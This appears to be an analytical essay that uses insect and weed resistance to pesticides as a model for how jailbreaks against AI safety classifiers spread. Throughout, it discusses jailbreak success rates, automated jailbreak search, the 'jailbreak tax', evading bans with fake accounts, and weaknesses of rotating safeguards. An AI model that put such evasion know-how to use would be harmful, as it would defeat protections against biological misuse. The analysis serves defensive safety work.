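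Honest users who asked about a laboratory result or a school biology lesson could be switched to the weaker model. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, retrained it, and reported about 85% fewer such switches. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions, but the announcement includes no figures on how well it withstands jailbreaks. Questions to Fable 5 about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers still couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their work. A stricter classifier blocks some of the uses the AI system is meant for, whereas extra toxin in a Bt plant doesn't stop the farmer from harvesting the crop.

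A stricter threshold can also help the jailbreaks that still work to spread. Suppose a safeguard lets through 10% of plain harmful requests and 80% of those that use a particular jailbreak, which gives the jailbreak an eightfold advantage. A stricter version lets through 1% of the plain requests and 40% of those that use the jailbreak. Fewer harmful answers get out, but the jailbreak now has a fortyfold advantage, so people have more reason to copy it. Only a version that also stopped nearly all uses of the jailbreak would remove the advantage.

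In the spray simulations by Helps and colleagues, higher doses also usually strengthened selection. An AI company would usually still be right to choose the stricter version, because its main aim is to prevent harmful answers, and in this example that version at least halves them for every type of request. But the company should expect the jailbreak that still works to become popular quickly.

### Blocking a request and banning a user

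Unlike a dead insect, a blocked attacker can try again, and knows from the refusal which attempt failed. Over two years of testing, Davies and his team built more sophisticated attacks each time developers improved their defences. Because their job is to keep trying, their behaviour is a good guide to what a determined attacker does, but a poor one to how many ordinary users give up.

Companies could hide from users that they have been blocked. The Frontier Model Forum lists an experimental method in which the system detects harmful use and then slows down or gives useless answers without telling the user. An attacker would waste time on failed methods and learn less from each attempt. The Forum warns that sophisticated users may notice, and that wrong answers could seriously mislead an honest researcher whom the system mistook for an attacker.

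Banning an account comes closer to killing the pest than blocking a single request does, because the attacker also loses access. The effect depends on how many banned people return. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure carries a 10% risk of a ban. If nobody returns after a ban, an attacker who keeps trying has about a 9% chance of ever succeeding. If nine in ten open another account after each ban, the chance rises to about 50%. If all of them do, every attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds. Real attackers would do better than this, however many return, because they learn from failures.

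Well-organised groups can evidently obtain new accounts in large numbers. Anthropic reports that people who distil a model, copying its abilities by collecting its answers, often use thousands of fake accounts. Distillation differs from jailbreaking but requires the same kind of access. The Forum notes that attackers can spread a harmful project over several accounts so that none of them looks suspicious, and can disguise their location to get round bans on whole countries.

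Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which relies on reporting by *The New York Times*, describes how several researchers evaded Anthropic's geographic restrictions and hid the purpose of their work. Anthropic cut them off in 2026, although it didn't know whether they were trying to develop a weapon. They had already got past one form of exclusion, which suggests that banning their accounts alone might not have kept them out for long.

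A company can make it harder for banned users to return. When Anthropic closed off one distillation method in Fable 5.1, it applied the change first to newly created developer accounts, to minimise disruption for existing customers. A banned user who came back with a new account would therefore have faced a tighter restriction than before. Daybreak goes further by tying access to a verified person and a physical key. Someone who loses approval there can't recover it just by registering another email address, so bans should work better among verified users than among the public, though verified users are also the least likely to need banning.

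### How much damage a refuge may allow

Farmers who plant a refuge accept some damage there in return for a toxin that lasts longer. In the copying example, with a 20% refuge, about one in five people who want harmful help get it from the first day. With a 50% refuge, half of them would get it, and the jailbreak would be delayed from becoming common by only five or six rounds of copying. A company might consider this trade-off for minor offences. For a biological weapon, a single success could do more damage than any delay would prevent.

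Anthropic publicly used this reasoning in 2025, when it tightened protection for a model that it had not shown to be dangerous. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company could not rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist build a far more destructive weapon. In that case, he said, "we want to bias towards caution." Anthropic gave a similar reason for blocking nearly all biology questions in Fable 5, where it judged that misuse could be catastrophic.

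The objection is also about who suffers the damage. A farmer who keeps a refuge mostly gives up part of the farm's own harvest, although the growing refuge in northern China was linked to more moths and greater losses on other crops. But the victims of a biological weapons attack would have had no part in a company's decision to let some harmful requests through.

Safeguards that obstruct a weapon-maker can also harm patients by delaying research on treatments, and Anthropic expects AI to do the most good in biology and medicine. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from work on the toxic components of snake venom, the kind of subject that a cautious classifier might block. The risk of blocking such research is a reason to give biologists verified access, but not to leave some attackers unopposed. Verified access is the only one of the three possible refuges that a developer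 could justify against biological weapons, because it does not depend on letting any attacker succeed.

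## What resistance costs the pest and the attacker

Resistance can have drawbacks for an insect. In Crowder and Carrière's simulations, these drawbacks allowed refuges to delay resistance greatly even in pests that don't mate, so drawbacks may also matter for jailbreaks, which don't mate either.

### Fitness costs and incomplete resistance

A fitness cost is the disadvantage of resistance where there is no toxin. Researchers measure it by rearing resistant and susceptible insects on food without Bt. If susceptible females leave an average of 100 offspring and resistant females leave 80, the fitness cost is 20%.

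Insects with incomplete resistance survive on a Bt crop, but less well than on the same crop without Bt. Researchers express this disadvantage as the ratio of the two survival rates. The resistant stem borers from South Africa survived about equally well on both kinds of maize, so their resistance was almost complete.

Resistance has a fitness cost because many resistance mutations damage a gut protein that the toxin would otherwise bind to, and damaged genes usually harm an insect in other ways. In *Fitness Cost of Resistance to Bt Cotton Linked with Increased Gossypol Content*, Williams, Ellers-Kirk and colleagues (2011) link the fitness cost in pink bollworms to higher levels of gossypol, a natural poison in cotton, in the larvae's bodies. The fitness cost differs between food plants, so the researchers suggest choosing refuge plants on which resistance harms the insects more.

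Both drawbacks delay resistance by making rr insects less successful, but only a cost can reverse it. The one-gene model shows why. Suppose that all ss and rs insects die on the crop. Let i be the survival of rr insects on the crop relative to toxin-free plants, and c their fitness cost on toxin-free plants. With a refuge of size ρ, the average success of each type is:

| Type | Average success |
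|---|---|
| ss and rs | ρ |
| rr | ρ(1 − c) + (1 − ρ)i |

The gene becomes rarer only if the disadvantage of rr insects in the refuge outweighs their advantage on the crop, that is, if ρc > (1 − ρ)i. Without a cost, they have no disadvantage in the refuge, so the gene keeps spreading, however slowly, even if very few of them survive on the crop. With a cost of 30% and an i of 0.43, the gene declines if the refuge exceeds 59% of the plants. If resistance were complete, the refuge would have to exceed 77%. Rotation also depends on a cost, because resistance to one control fades while growers use another only if it carries a cost.

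A smaller refuge can be enough if rs insects, which carry nearly all copies of a rare resistance gene, gain nothing from it on the Bt crop and do worse because of it in the refuge. *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* (Carrière and Tabashnik, 2023) gives averages for American pink bollworms, which are an example. On ordinary cotton, one copy of a resistance gene lowers their fitness by about 10% and two copies by 20%. Resistant larvae survive on Bt cotton at 46% of their rate on ordinary cotton.

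In the model with a 25% refuge, the gene becomes rarer with these figures as long as it makes up less than about 7% of copies. Above that level, there are enough rr insects for it to spread. If resistance were complete, the limit would be about 3%. In the models in *Reversing insect adaptation to transgenic insecticidal plants* (2001), resistance is also more likely to reverse when costs affect insects with one copy, the gene is rare, refuges are large and resistance is incomplete.

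### The link with practical resistance

Carrière and Tabashnik also tested whether these drawbacks are smaller in pests that have evolved practical resistance to crops with one toxin. Across 66 studies of nine species, the average cost was 14% in cases with practical resistance and 30% in cases without it. They assessed incomplete resistance using 24 studies of seven species. Resistant insects survived 76% as well on the Bt crop as on the ordinary one in cases with practical resistance, and 43% as well in cases without it.

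The evidence on incomplete resistance (P = 0.014) is stronger than the evidence on costs. The difference in costs is borderline (P = 0.054) only after Carrière and Tabashnik excluded the sugarcane borer, a species without practical resistance in which the average cost was zero. With the borer included, the averages are 14% and 21%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.42).

The borer data may be flawed. In five of nine comparisons, resistant borers and their crossbred offspring were both healthier than the susceptible strain, which suggests that inbreeding may have weakened the susceptible insects. But these data were checked for flaws because the result stood out, so the test that excludes the borer is weaker evidence than its P value suggests.

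The drawbacks also may not be the reason resistance was delayed. Carrière and Tabashnik suggest that a pest that the toxin harms only slightly may need just a small genetic change to survive, and that small changes may have smaller drawbacks. One copy of the resistance gene may then be enough, and resistant insects may do almost as well on the crop as off it. A weak dose could therefore explain both the resistance and all these traits.

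Their simulations separate the effects and show that dominance mattered most. With a 10% refuge and no drawbacks, a resistance gene took 129 generations to rise from 0.1% to over 50% if it was recessive, but only seven if it was partly dominant (h = 0.26). The table shows how many generations the partly dominant gene took with and without each drawback. "Incomplete" means that survival on the Bt crop was 43% as high as on ordinary plants.

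| Refuge | No drawback | 30% cost | Incomplete resistance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| 40% | 21 | 21 | 42 | 47 |
| 60% | 41 | 46 | 88 | over 400 |
| 70% | 61 | 77 | 133 | over 400 |

A fitness cost, which makes resistant insects do worse than susceptible ones in the refuge, has almost no effect when the refuge is small, because few insects live there. Incomplete resistance, where the toxin still harms resistant insects somewhat, delays the spread of resistance at every refuge size. With a refuge of 60% or more, the two together delay it far longer than either does alone.

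### Resistance without a measurable cost

Some insects seem to become resistant without any disadvantage. In *Inheritance and Fitness Cost of Laboratory-Selected Resistance to Cry1Ab in Hyphantria cunea*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied the fall webworm, a moth that attacks poplars and many other trees. They exposed larvae to a Bt toxin for eight generations, until it took 45 times as much toxin to kill half of them. When reared without toxin, the resistant strain reproduced 95% as well as the original strain, and the difference was not statistically significant.

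The experiment could have missed a moderate fitness cost. It compared three groups of 90 larvae from each strain, and relative fitness varied between groups with a standard deviation of 0.10, so a true cost of 14% might not have shown up. The larvae also ate artificial food, and Liu and colleagues note that costs in the field may differ.

A field case from Puerto Rico suggests that resistance can last. In *Susceptibility of Fall Armyworms (Spodoptera frugiperda J.E.) from Mexico and Puerto Rico*, Gutierrez-Moreno, Mota-Sanchez and colleagues (2020) tested armyworms collected there in 2016, by their account ten years after farmers stopped growing maize with the single toxin Cry1F. Their highest dose of Cry1F, 57 times the amount that killed half of a susceptible strain, did not kill half of these insects. They link this stability to earlier findings that the resistance had no strong fitness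 cost. However, some newer maize on the island contains Cry1F together with other toxins, so selection had not stopped completely.

The fitness costs of resistance can differ even within one species. *Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* lists strains of that beetle that were all resistant to the same toxin, some with costs and others without. Where costs exist, they usually take many generations to make a resistance gene rarer, according to *Inheritance and Fitness Costs of Laboratory-Selected Resistance to Gpp34/Tpp35Ab1 Corn*. Farmers therefore can't count on resistance fading soon after they stop using a toxin.

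### The jailbreak tax

The nearest counterpart among jailbreaks is the jailbreak tax, the loss of answer quality when a model is jailbroken. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term and a way to measure it. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon are any good, and outsiders usually have no unprotected version of the model for comparison. The team therefore made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers, jailbroke the models, and graded their answers.

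If B is the share of questions that the original model answers correctly, and J is the share of the jailbroken model's answers that are correct, then:

jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

A model that falls from 90% to 60% has a tax of one third. J excludes refusals, so the tax measures answer quality separately from how often the jailbreak works.

Nikolić and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack. Some barely reduced accuracy, while the worst cut it by 92% in mathematics. Attacks that worked equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts. They also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on sums reworded to sound dangerous, which its ordinary safety training led it to refuse. Some attacks got it to answer in over 99% of cases, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

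The tax resembles incomplete resistance more than a fitness cost, because it applies only while someone is getting past a safeguard. An insect carries its resistance gene into a refuge, whereas a person using an unprotected system can leave out the jailbreak, ask plainly and get the model's best answer. In the one-gene model, c is therefore zero, so unprotected systems can't make a jailbreak rarer. People may stop using it, but disuse doesn't make a saved copy less effective.

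The tax could still slow the spread of a jailbreak if people preferred methods that give better answers. In the earlier copying example, where a fifth of use is unprotected, a jailbreak with no tax spreads to half of users between the fourth and fifth rounds. If people copy methods in proportion to the quality of the help they bring, a tax of 33% delays this by only about one round, while a tax of 92% delays it until the 25th. These delays assume that people can recognise a bad answer, and novices often can't. The tax also limits harm more directly, because worse answers can do less damage however widely the jailbreak spreads.

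### Smaller losses in stronger models

Early results from Anthropic suggested that this benefit could be large. Cunningham and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, to measure how two attacks affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy. It fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other, relative drops of 56% and 34%. They found this only slightly reassuring, because the difference between the two drops suggested that attackers could find methods that reduced accuracy less.

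Four months later, in May 2026, another Anthropic team reported much smaller losses. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, and the rest from published research. The five tests were multiple-choice, mainly in biology. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of presenting the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They ran the strongest model, Opus 4.6, both normally and with maximum reasoning.

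| Model | GPQA Diamond without a jailbreak | GPQA Diamond, average with a jailbreak | Average relative loss on all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 92.4% | 87.3% | 7.7% |

Most of the remaining 7.7% comes from a single test, on planning the cloning of DNA, where the average score fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. The average loss on the other four tests was 3.5%. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning still beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on every test. An attacker would therefore get better answers by jailbreaking the newer model than by using an unprotected copy of the older one.

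Nikolić and colleagues had found no such trend, with the tax about as high in Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model as in the smaller ones. But that model scored 82.8% on a set of biosecurity questions without a jailbreak, close to the 82.2% that Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the newer study, scored on questions from the same collection. The tax may therefore start to shrink only in models more capable than those available to the earlier study. This seems to be partly because weaker models often failed to work out what a disguised question meant.

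Jailbreaks lowered scores more on tasks that need reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond but 12.0% on the biosecurity questions, which mostly test recall. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that five tests are too few to establish the pattern. In a preliminary experiment, they had a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carry out longer research tasks using tools, and nine jailbreaks cut its score by an average of 40%. Anyone who uses a jailbroken model for a whole project may therefore still get much worse results, at least until someone adapts the jailbreaks to such work.

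The averages also include many jailbreaks that no longer work. Zhu and colleagues sent 25 harmful biology requests through each jailbreak and checked the exchanges with Anthropic's current classifier. Most jailbreaks rarely got past it. Some of the complex ones got past it in 52–92% of cases but reduced the model's performance by about a third. The next best attack succeeded 84% of the time on two of the three models tested, with a performance loss of 10–14%.

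The strongest attack, which uses the automated technique that the AI Security Institute introduced in February 2026, avoided this trade-off. It got past the classifier in 92–100% of cases with a loss of less than 5%. On Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning, the loss across the five tests was 2%. Among 135 variants from one search run, those better at fooling the classifier did not produce worse answers (r = −0.07). A trade-off is not guaranteed in insects either, as the webworm suggests, but their resistance mutations often damage something they need. A jailbreak that fools a separate classifier need not interfere with the model that writes the answer.

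Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. A developer who does want to rely on it should first measure it for the particular model, jailbreak and task. The study tested only one company's models and used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones, so the exact losses may differ elsewhere. The advice is still sound, because a single attack with almost no tax would defeat a safety case that depends on the tax.

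### Time, money, accounts and the law

Most of an attacker's other costs fall on the person who finds the jailbreak. FAR.AI estimates that a random search against the best-defended models would cost at least roughly $14,000. If 1,000 people used the result, that would be $14 each. Someone who copies a jailbreak doesn't have to repeat the search, whereas a moth that inherits a resistance gene also inherits its disadvantages. High search costs can therefore delay the first successful jailbreak without slowing its spread.

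Automation mainly reduces the time and skill an attacker needs. In a reward programme for red-teamers, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got fully detailed answers past one version of Anthropic's classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort. Such tools replace some of the expert's work with computing time, which someone with money but little skill can buy. Once a program that runs the whole search is public, its users need even less skill.

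Automated searches send many requests, which puts an attacker's accounts at risk of being banned. Red-teamers testing two versions of the classifiers submitted about 113,000 queries for each serious weakness they found. A weakness counted as serious if the attack drew harmful detail on more than five of eight questions. The red-teamers had permission, so they didn't risk a ban. If a real attacker's account lasted for 1,000 queries, the same search would use up more than 100 accounts. Getting that many accounts is a minor obstacle if each needs only an email address, but a serious one if each needs a verified identity.

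A ban is also the closest attackers come to a true fitness cost. A banned user can't use the account for harmless work either, so the penalty applies even where the safeguard would not have blocked anything. People who merely copy a jailbreak avoid the effort of finding one, but they still risk a ban. That risk lasts only as long as the company can recognise the jailbreak and keep banned users from returning.

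Legal risk should outlast the attacker's other burdens, because the person who runs a program remains responsible for what it does. But the risk comes mainly from the crime rather than the jailbreak, so someone who gets the same help from an unprotected model faces it too. It can discourage people from trying at all, but it gives them little reason to prefer one technique to another. It deters only people who expect to be identified and care about the punishment, and someone planning a mass killing may not be one of them.

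Attackers also need the skill to use a model's answer. The novices in the Talos logs got past safeguards easily but still ended up with crude tools. Automation will reduce this need too, as models take over more of the work that follows. For now, the 40% loss on longer research tasks suggests that a jailbroken model does that work less well than it answers questions.

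## Rotating controls and changing safeguards

Farmers who rotate controls hope that resistance to one product will fade while they use another. This happens only if resistant pests survive or reproduce less well than other pests when the product is absent. A saved jailbreak has no such disadvantage, so rotation seems to offer AI companies little of this benefit. It may still help them in another way, because attackers, unlike insects, learn from each attempt, and a safeguard that keeps changing may be harder to learn from.

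### Four ways to use two products

The REX Consortium (2013), in *Heterogeneity of selection and the evolution of resistance*, compares four strategies for using more than one pesticide or drug.

| Strategy | How a farmer uses products A and B |
|---|---|
| Sequence | A until it fails, then B |
| Rotation | A and B in turn, in a repeated order |
| Mosaic | A on some fields and B on others at the same time |
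| Mixture | A and B together on the same field |

Sequence is the most common of the four and rarely effective, according to Johnson and colleagues. Rotation is no better than sequence when resistance has no fitness cost. Suppose that two products, A and B, each last for 25 generations of use, as in the one-gene model with a 20% refuge and 5% survival of rs insects. In sequence, A fails after generation 25 and B after generation 50. In rotation, growers use A in the odd generations and B in the even ones, so A reaches its 25th use in generation 49 and B in generation 50.

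The REX Consortium expects rotation to help because control B kills most offspring of the insects that survived control A. However, B kills insects susceptible to A at the same rate. If 100 insects resist A and 900 don't, and B kills 99% of each group, one resistant and nine susceptible insects remain. The population is much smaller, but a tenth of it still resists A.

Rotating herbicides can be worthwhile for weed control even if it doesn't slow resistance. *Theoretical assessment of persistence and adaptation in weeds with complex life cycles* simulates herbicide use against Johnsongrass. In the simulations, rotating two herbicides did not reduce the risk of resistance compared with using one, and frequent switching favoured plants that resisted both. The paper also cites a field experiment on blackgrass, a weed of wheat, in which yearly rotation left the weed 59% less dense after seven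 years than a single type of herbicide did.

### How much a fitness cost helps

Now suppose that a rare resistance gene becomes 1.2 times as common in each generation that growers use a product, and 10% rarer in each generation that they don't. To keep the gene from spreading, they need n generations off for each one on, where:

1.2 × 0.9ⁿ = 1, so n = ln 1.2 / ln(1/0.9) ≈ 1.7

With two products in rotation, each is used every other generation, and the gene for resistance to it becomes 8% more common per cycle (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). Growers could then use each product about 30 times before resistance to it became ten times as common, compared with 13 times if they used it continuously. With three products, the gene would become about 3% rarer per cycle (1.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.972).

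The answer depends heavily on the cost and on how strongly the product selects for resistance.

| Decline per generation out of use | Generations off per generation on, 1.2-fold growth in use | Generations off per generation on, fivefold growth in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| 5% | 3.6 | 31 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 15 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 7 |

In the one-gene model, fully dominant resistance grows fivefold with a 20% refuge. Few growers have 16 distinct products to rotate. If resistance stays rare throughout, the length of each product's turn matters less than the ratio of time in use to time out of use. Programmes that spray houses against mosquitoes usually change insecticide once a year, according to *Management of insecticide resistance in the major Aedes vectors of arboviruses*.

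Growers also can't count on resistance to carry a fitness penalty. Nogueira Alves and colleagues argue that long evolution has already reduced the penalties of many of the detoxification genes that insects use against pesticides. The REX Consortium adds that further mutations can remove a penalty, or that a form of resistance with a smaller penalty can replace one with a larger penalty.

Some researchers have therefore looked for pairs of products where resistance to one makes a pest more vulnerable to the other. Each product would then more readily kill the pests that had survived the other. *Increasing ecological heterogeneity can constrain biopesticide resistance evolution* (Mangan, Bussière and colleagues, 2023) reports that this has seldom worked in practice. If resistance involves only a few genes, mating can soon combine them in insects that resist both products.

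### When a mixture does better

When growers rotate insecticides A and B, an insect that resists only A has its full advantage over susceptible insects whenever growers use A. If they mix the two instead, B can kill that insect in the same generation. Whether mixing slows resistance depends on how well the insecticides kill and how many pests they reach.

The formulas in Li, Kanitz and Madgwick (2026), in *The effect of linkage disequilibrium on the evolution of resistance*, make this easy to check. Let x be the share of pests exposed and m the share of exposed susceptible pests that each product kills. Suppose that resistance to A is rare and free of cost, and that one copy of the gene protects completely. Over two generations, the gene grows by these factors:

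rotation: 1 / (1 − xm)

mixture: [(1 − x + x(1 − m)) / (1 − x + x(1 − m)²)]²

| Pests exposed | Susceptible pests killed by each product | Growth in rotation | Growth in a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 4.8-fold | 1.08-fold |
| 80% | 50% | 1.7-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 100% | 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

In the first case, B kills nearly all the exposed insects that resist A, so resisting A helps them little. In the second, half of them survive B, and they gain an advantage in every generation instead of every other one. In the last case, no susceptible insects escape treatment, so even a few resistant survivors have a very large relative advantage. However, the mixture kills 99.99% of susceptible insects in this case and might wipe out a small population before resistance could spread.

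Li and colleagues compared the strategies across 30,000 random combinations of conditions. Rotation did better in 74% of them when the model left out chance. When the model allowed rare genes to disappear by chance, rotation did better in 58% and mixtures in 38%. The sample included products of every strength, even ones too weak for a farmer to buy, so these percentages don't describe real farms. Mixtures did best when both products killed well and many pests escaped exposure. Two of the three authors work for Syngenta, which sells pesticides.

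Results from older models favoured mixtures more strongly. The REX Consortium found 16 models that compared mixtures with rotation, and mixtures performed better in 14 of them. *Optimal management strategy of insecticide resistance under various insect life histories* reports that many field researchers remain sceptical of mixtures, partly because a mixture intensifies selection while rotation relaxes it.

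### Insecticide and fungicide experiments

Rotation has done better in experiments than the calculation above suggests. The REX Consortium found nine experiments, all on insecticides, that compared rotation with sequence. Rotation delayed resistance longer in seven and equally long in two. Eight experiments compared mixtures with rotation. Mixtures did better in two, rotation did better in one, and the other five showed no difference.

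The experiments may have favoured rotation by stopping too soon. Most ran for a fixed number of generations, often long enough for resistance to evolve to a product used alone but not to products used in combination. This may also explain why mixtures and rotation so often tied. Rotation uses each product less over a fixed period, so a better result for rotation doesn't show that each product stays effective for more uses. In its supplementary tables, the REX Consortium marks all nine studies comparing rotation with sequence as having both design problems, such as a lack of replicates, and incorrect comparisons.

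Fungicide trials separate the effect of using a product less from the effect of alternating it with another. *Governing Principles Can Guide Fungicide-Resistance Management Tactics* (van den Bosch, Oliver and colleagues, 2014) measures selection as the difference in growth rate between resistant and sensitive strains, multiplied by the time the fungus is exposed. If growers keep every spray of fungicide A and add sprays of B in between, neither quantity should change. Four of five experiments found no effect on selection for resistance to A, and the fifth may have involved cross-resistance. If growers replace some sprays of A with B, exposure to A falls. Selection for resistance to A fell in 12 of 15 such experiments and did not change in the other three.

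Adding fungicide B to sprays of fungicide A reduced selection for resistance to A in 43 of 49 experiments, because B slows the growth of both resistant and sensitive strains. Nearly all of these experiments tracked resistance only to A, so they don't show how long B would stay effective.

A fairer comparison keeps the total amount of each fungicide the same. Every spray of the mixture then contains a half dose of each, and two half doses of a fungicide usually select for resistance more strongly than one full dose. Even so, mixtures selected less strongly than alternation in six of 12 experiments and more strongly in two, with no difference in four. Elderfield, Lopez-Ruiz and colleagues (2018) compared yields in models of a wheat disease and a grapevine disease in *Using Epidemiological Principles to Explain Fungicide Resistance Management Tactics*. They found that mixtures gave the larger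 total yield before resistance made control uneconomic, provided that growers chose the best doses. At full label doses, either strategy could give the larger yield.

How well alternation delays resistance also depends on the choice of fungicides. In *Antifungal alternation can be beneficial for durability*, Ballu, Despréaux and colleagues (2023) grew 56 laboratory lines of a wheat fungus for 12 weekly cycles under 14 different treatments. They used three fungicides, one each with a high, medium and low risk of resistance. When they used any one fungicide continuously, resistance to it became established within six weeks. When they alternated the medium-risk and low-risk fungicides, resistance in some lines had not become established after 12 weeks.

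Alternating the low-risk fungicide with the high-risk one instead made resistance to the low-risk one evolve 82% faster per week of exposure. The experiment's set-up may partly explain this. Whenever a treatment left too few spores in a line, the researchers added susceptible spores from an untreated line, which acted like a refuge. The high-risk fungicide soon stopped killing enough spores to trigger these additions. Switching every week instead of every three weeks made little difference.

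### Herbicides and broader resistance

The best-known field evidence against simple rotation comes from waterhemp, a weed of the American Corn Belt. A study of 105 grain fields in Illinois found that resistance to the herbicide glyphosate was more common where farmers rotated herbicides every year. Fields where farmers used an average of 2.5 types of herbicide per application were 83 times less likely to develop resistant waterhemp within four to six years than fields where they used 1.5, according to farmdoc, a University of Illinois advisory service.

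The study did not assign these practices at random, so farmers who already had trouble with waterhemp may have been more likely to rotate, and those who mixed herbicides may have differed in other ways. Mixing works only if every herbicide in the tank kills the weed. *Managing the evolution of herbicide resistance* (2016), which presents the study, concludes that mixing may delay resistance but is unlikely to prevent it. Advice to farmers changed very quickly, according to the university's College of Agricultural, Consumer & Environmental Sciences, and one of the researchers has since warned that mixing has become overused.

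Mixtures may select for a more general kind of resistance. Comont, Lowe and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of generalist resistance to herbicide mixtures reveals a trade-off*, tested blackgrass from 132 wheat fields on 71 English farms. In 79% of the populations, at least a fifth of plants survived each of three herbicides. Some plants had mutations in the protein that a herbicide attacks, and these mutations protect only against herbicides with that target. Others had high levels of a protein linked to breaking down several types of herbicide.

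Fields where farmers had mixed herbicides more had fewer of the specific mutations but more of the general protein. These fields had less resistance to the one herbicide that only the specific mutations protected against, but no detectable difference in overall resistance to the other two. The general protein was also more common where farmers had used a wider variety of herbicides, so rotation may carry the same risk. These are correlations, but laboratory experiments found a similar pattern. In Ballu and colleagues' experiment, strains treated with more fungicides were resistant to more fungicides. Mixtures had a similar effect in *Are Efficient-Dose Mixtures a Solution to Reduce Fungicide Load*, although the broader resistance was often weaker.

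Both strategies also need a supply of distinct products. *Challenges facing the management of pesticide resistance* (Smith, Martins and colleagues, 2026) recommends rotating, mixing or sequencing products that work in different ways, but warns that European regulators are withdrawing products faster than companies can replace them. One new class of insecticide could be the first to reach European farmers in 20 years. Most of the paper's authors work for pesticide companies, which have an interest in keeping products on the market.

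### Resting a safeguard

An AI company could rotate classifiers, models or system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message). If it replaces a classifier after attackers have found a jailbreak for it, and brings the classifier back a year later, the jailbreak will probably still work, because disuse doesn't weaken a saved copy. In the calculation above, the decline per generation out of use is zero, so no period of rest is long enough to make the jailbreak stop working.

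The assumption that a control lasts for a fixed number of generations also fails for AI safeguards. Halving the number of seasons in which farmers spray a product halves the number of insect generations exposed to it. But an attacker can run as many rounds of automated search in a day as they can afford, so they can make up for the days when a safeguard is not in use by searching faster when it is.

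AI companies have a better option than either rotating safeguards or replacing them one after another, as a farmer might with pesticides. A farmer who replaces pesticide A with pesticide B loses control of any pests that only A still killed. A company can train a new classifier on both the attacks that got past the old one and those it stopped, and OpenAI already retests new models against old jailbreaks. Going back to an earlier version would lose some of that progress.

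Pairing products so that each works especially well against the pests that survive the other is more promising. A disguise that hides a harmful request from one classifier may make the message look odd to another. The safeguard that ChatGPT seems to have gained in late 2023 worked somewhat like this, since it refused even simple sums if they came with a known jailbreak. But such a pair works best if both classifiers check every message. If they take turns, an attacker can use the disguise when the classifier that would detect it is off.

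### A moving target

Rotation may still help by disrupting the search for new jailbreaks, an approach computer security specialists call a moving-target defence. Operating systems, for example, load parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so an attack that relies on a fixed address usually fails. Rotating pest controls doesn't have this effect, because insect populations don't search for ways around them.

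The AI Security Institute's experts needed about seven hours to break the better defended of two models. If the model's safeguards had changed every hour, the experts would have had to keep adjusting to a new target. But if the company had rotated among only five safeguards, the experts could have resumed work on each one when it returned. At seven hours each, they would have had a jailbreak for all five after 35 hours, and resting the safeguards would not have undone that work. Rotating among a fixed set of safeguards therefore multiplies the attacker's effort by at most the number of safeguards, and by less if a jailbreak for one also works on others.

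Random choice also makes feedback less reliable. Suppose a company picks one of three classifiers at random for each request, and a candidate jailbreak beats only one of them. Two attempts in three will fail, so the attacker needs eight attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Without random choice, finding a serious weakness in Anthropic's classifiers would use up about 113 accounts if each lasted for 1,000 queries. Repeating every query eight times would raise that to about 900. This estimate is high because a sensible attacker would repeat only the most promising attempts, but it suggests that varying the classifiers is more useful when the company also makes attempts expensive.

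Once an attacker has found a jailbreak that beats one of the three classifiers, choosing a classifier at random for each request offers much less protection. Someone who sends the jailbreak five times has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. Because it sometimes succeeds, the attacker can keep it and improve it. If all three classifiers checked every request, the jailbreak would never get through, and it would look to the attacker like any other failed attempt.

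A company could instead assign each account to one classifier for a long period, which would be a mosaic. A jailbreak that beats one classifier would then work for only about a third of the people who copied it. Models of antibiotic use in hospitals mostly favour giving different patients different drugs over switching the whole hospital every few months, because bacteria breed many times between switches. The evidence from patients is thin, since the REX Consortium found only two comparisons in intensive care units, with opposite results. Attackers can likewise search many times between switches, so a mosaic may slow copying better than scheduled rotation does. It would not stop an attacker with several accounts from studying all three classifiers.

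The benefit of either method depends on how different the safeguards are. A program can easily generate thousands of differently worded system prompts, but they all instruct the same model, and a jailbreak that exploits a weakness in the model's training may work against most of them. Separately designed classifiers are likely to differ more, but a company can build and run only a few. Randomizing memory addresses avoids this tradeoff, because an operating system can easily choose among a very large number of them, and knowing one doesn't help an attacker who needs another.

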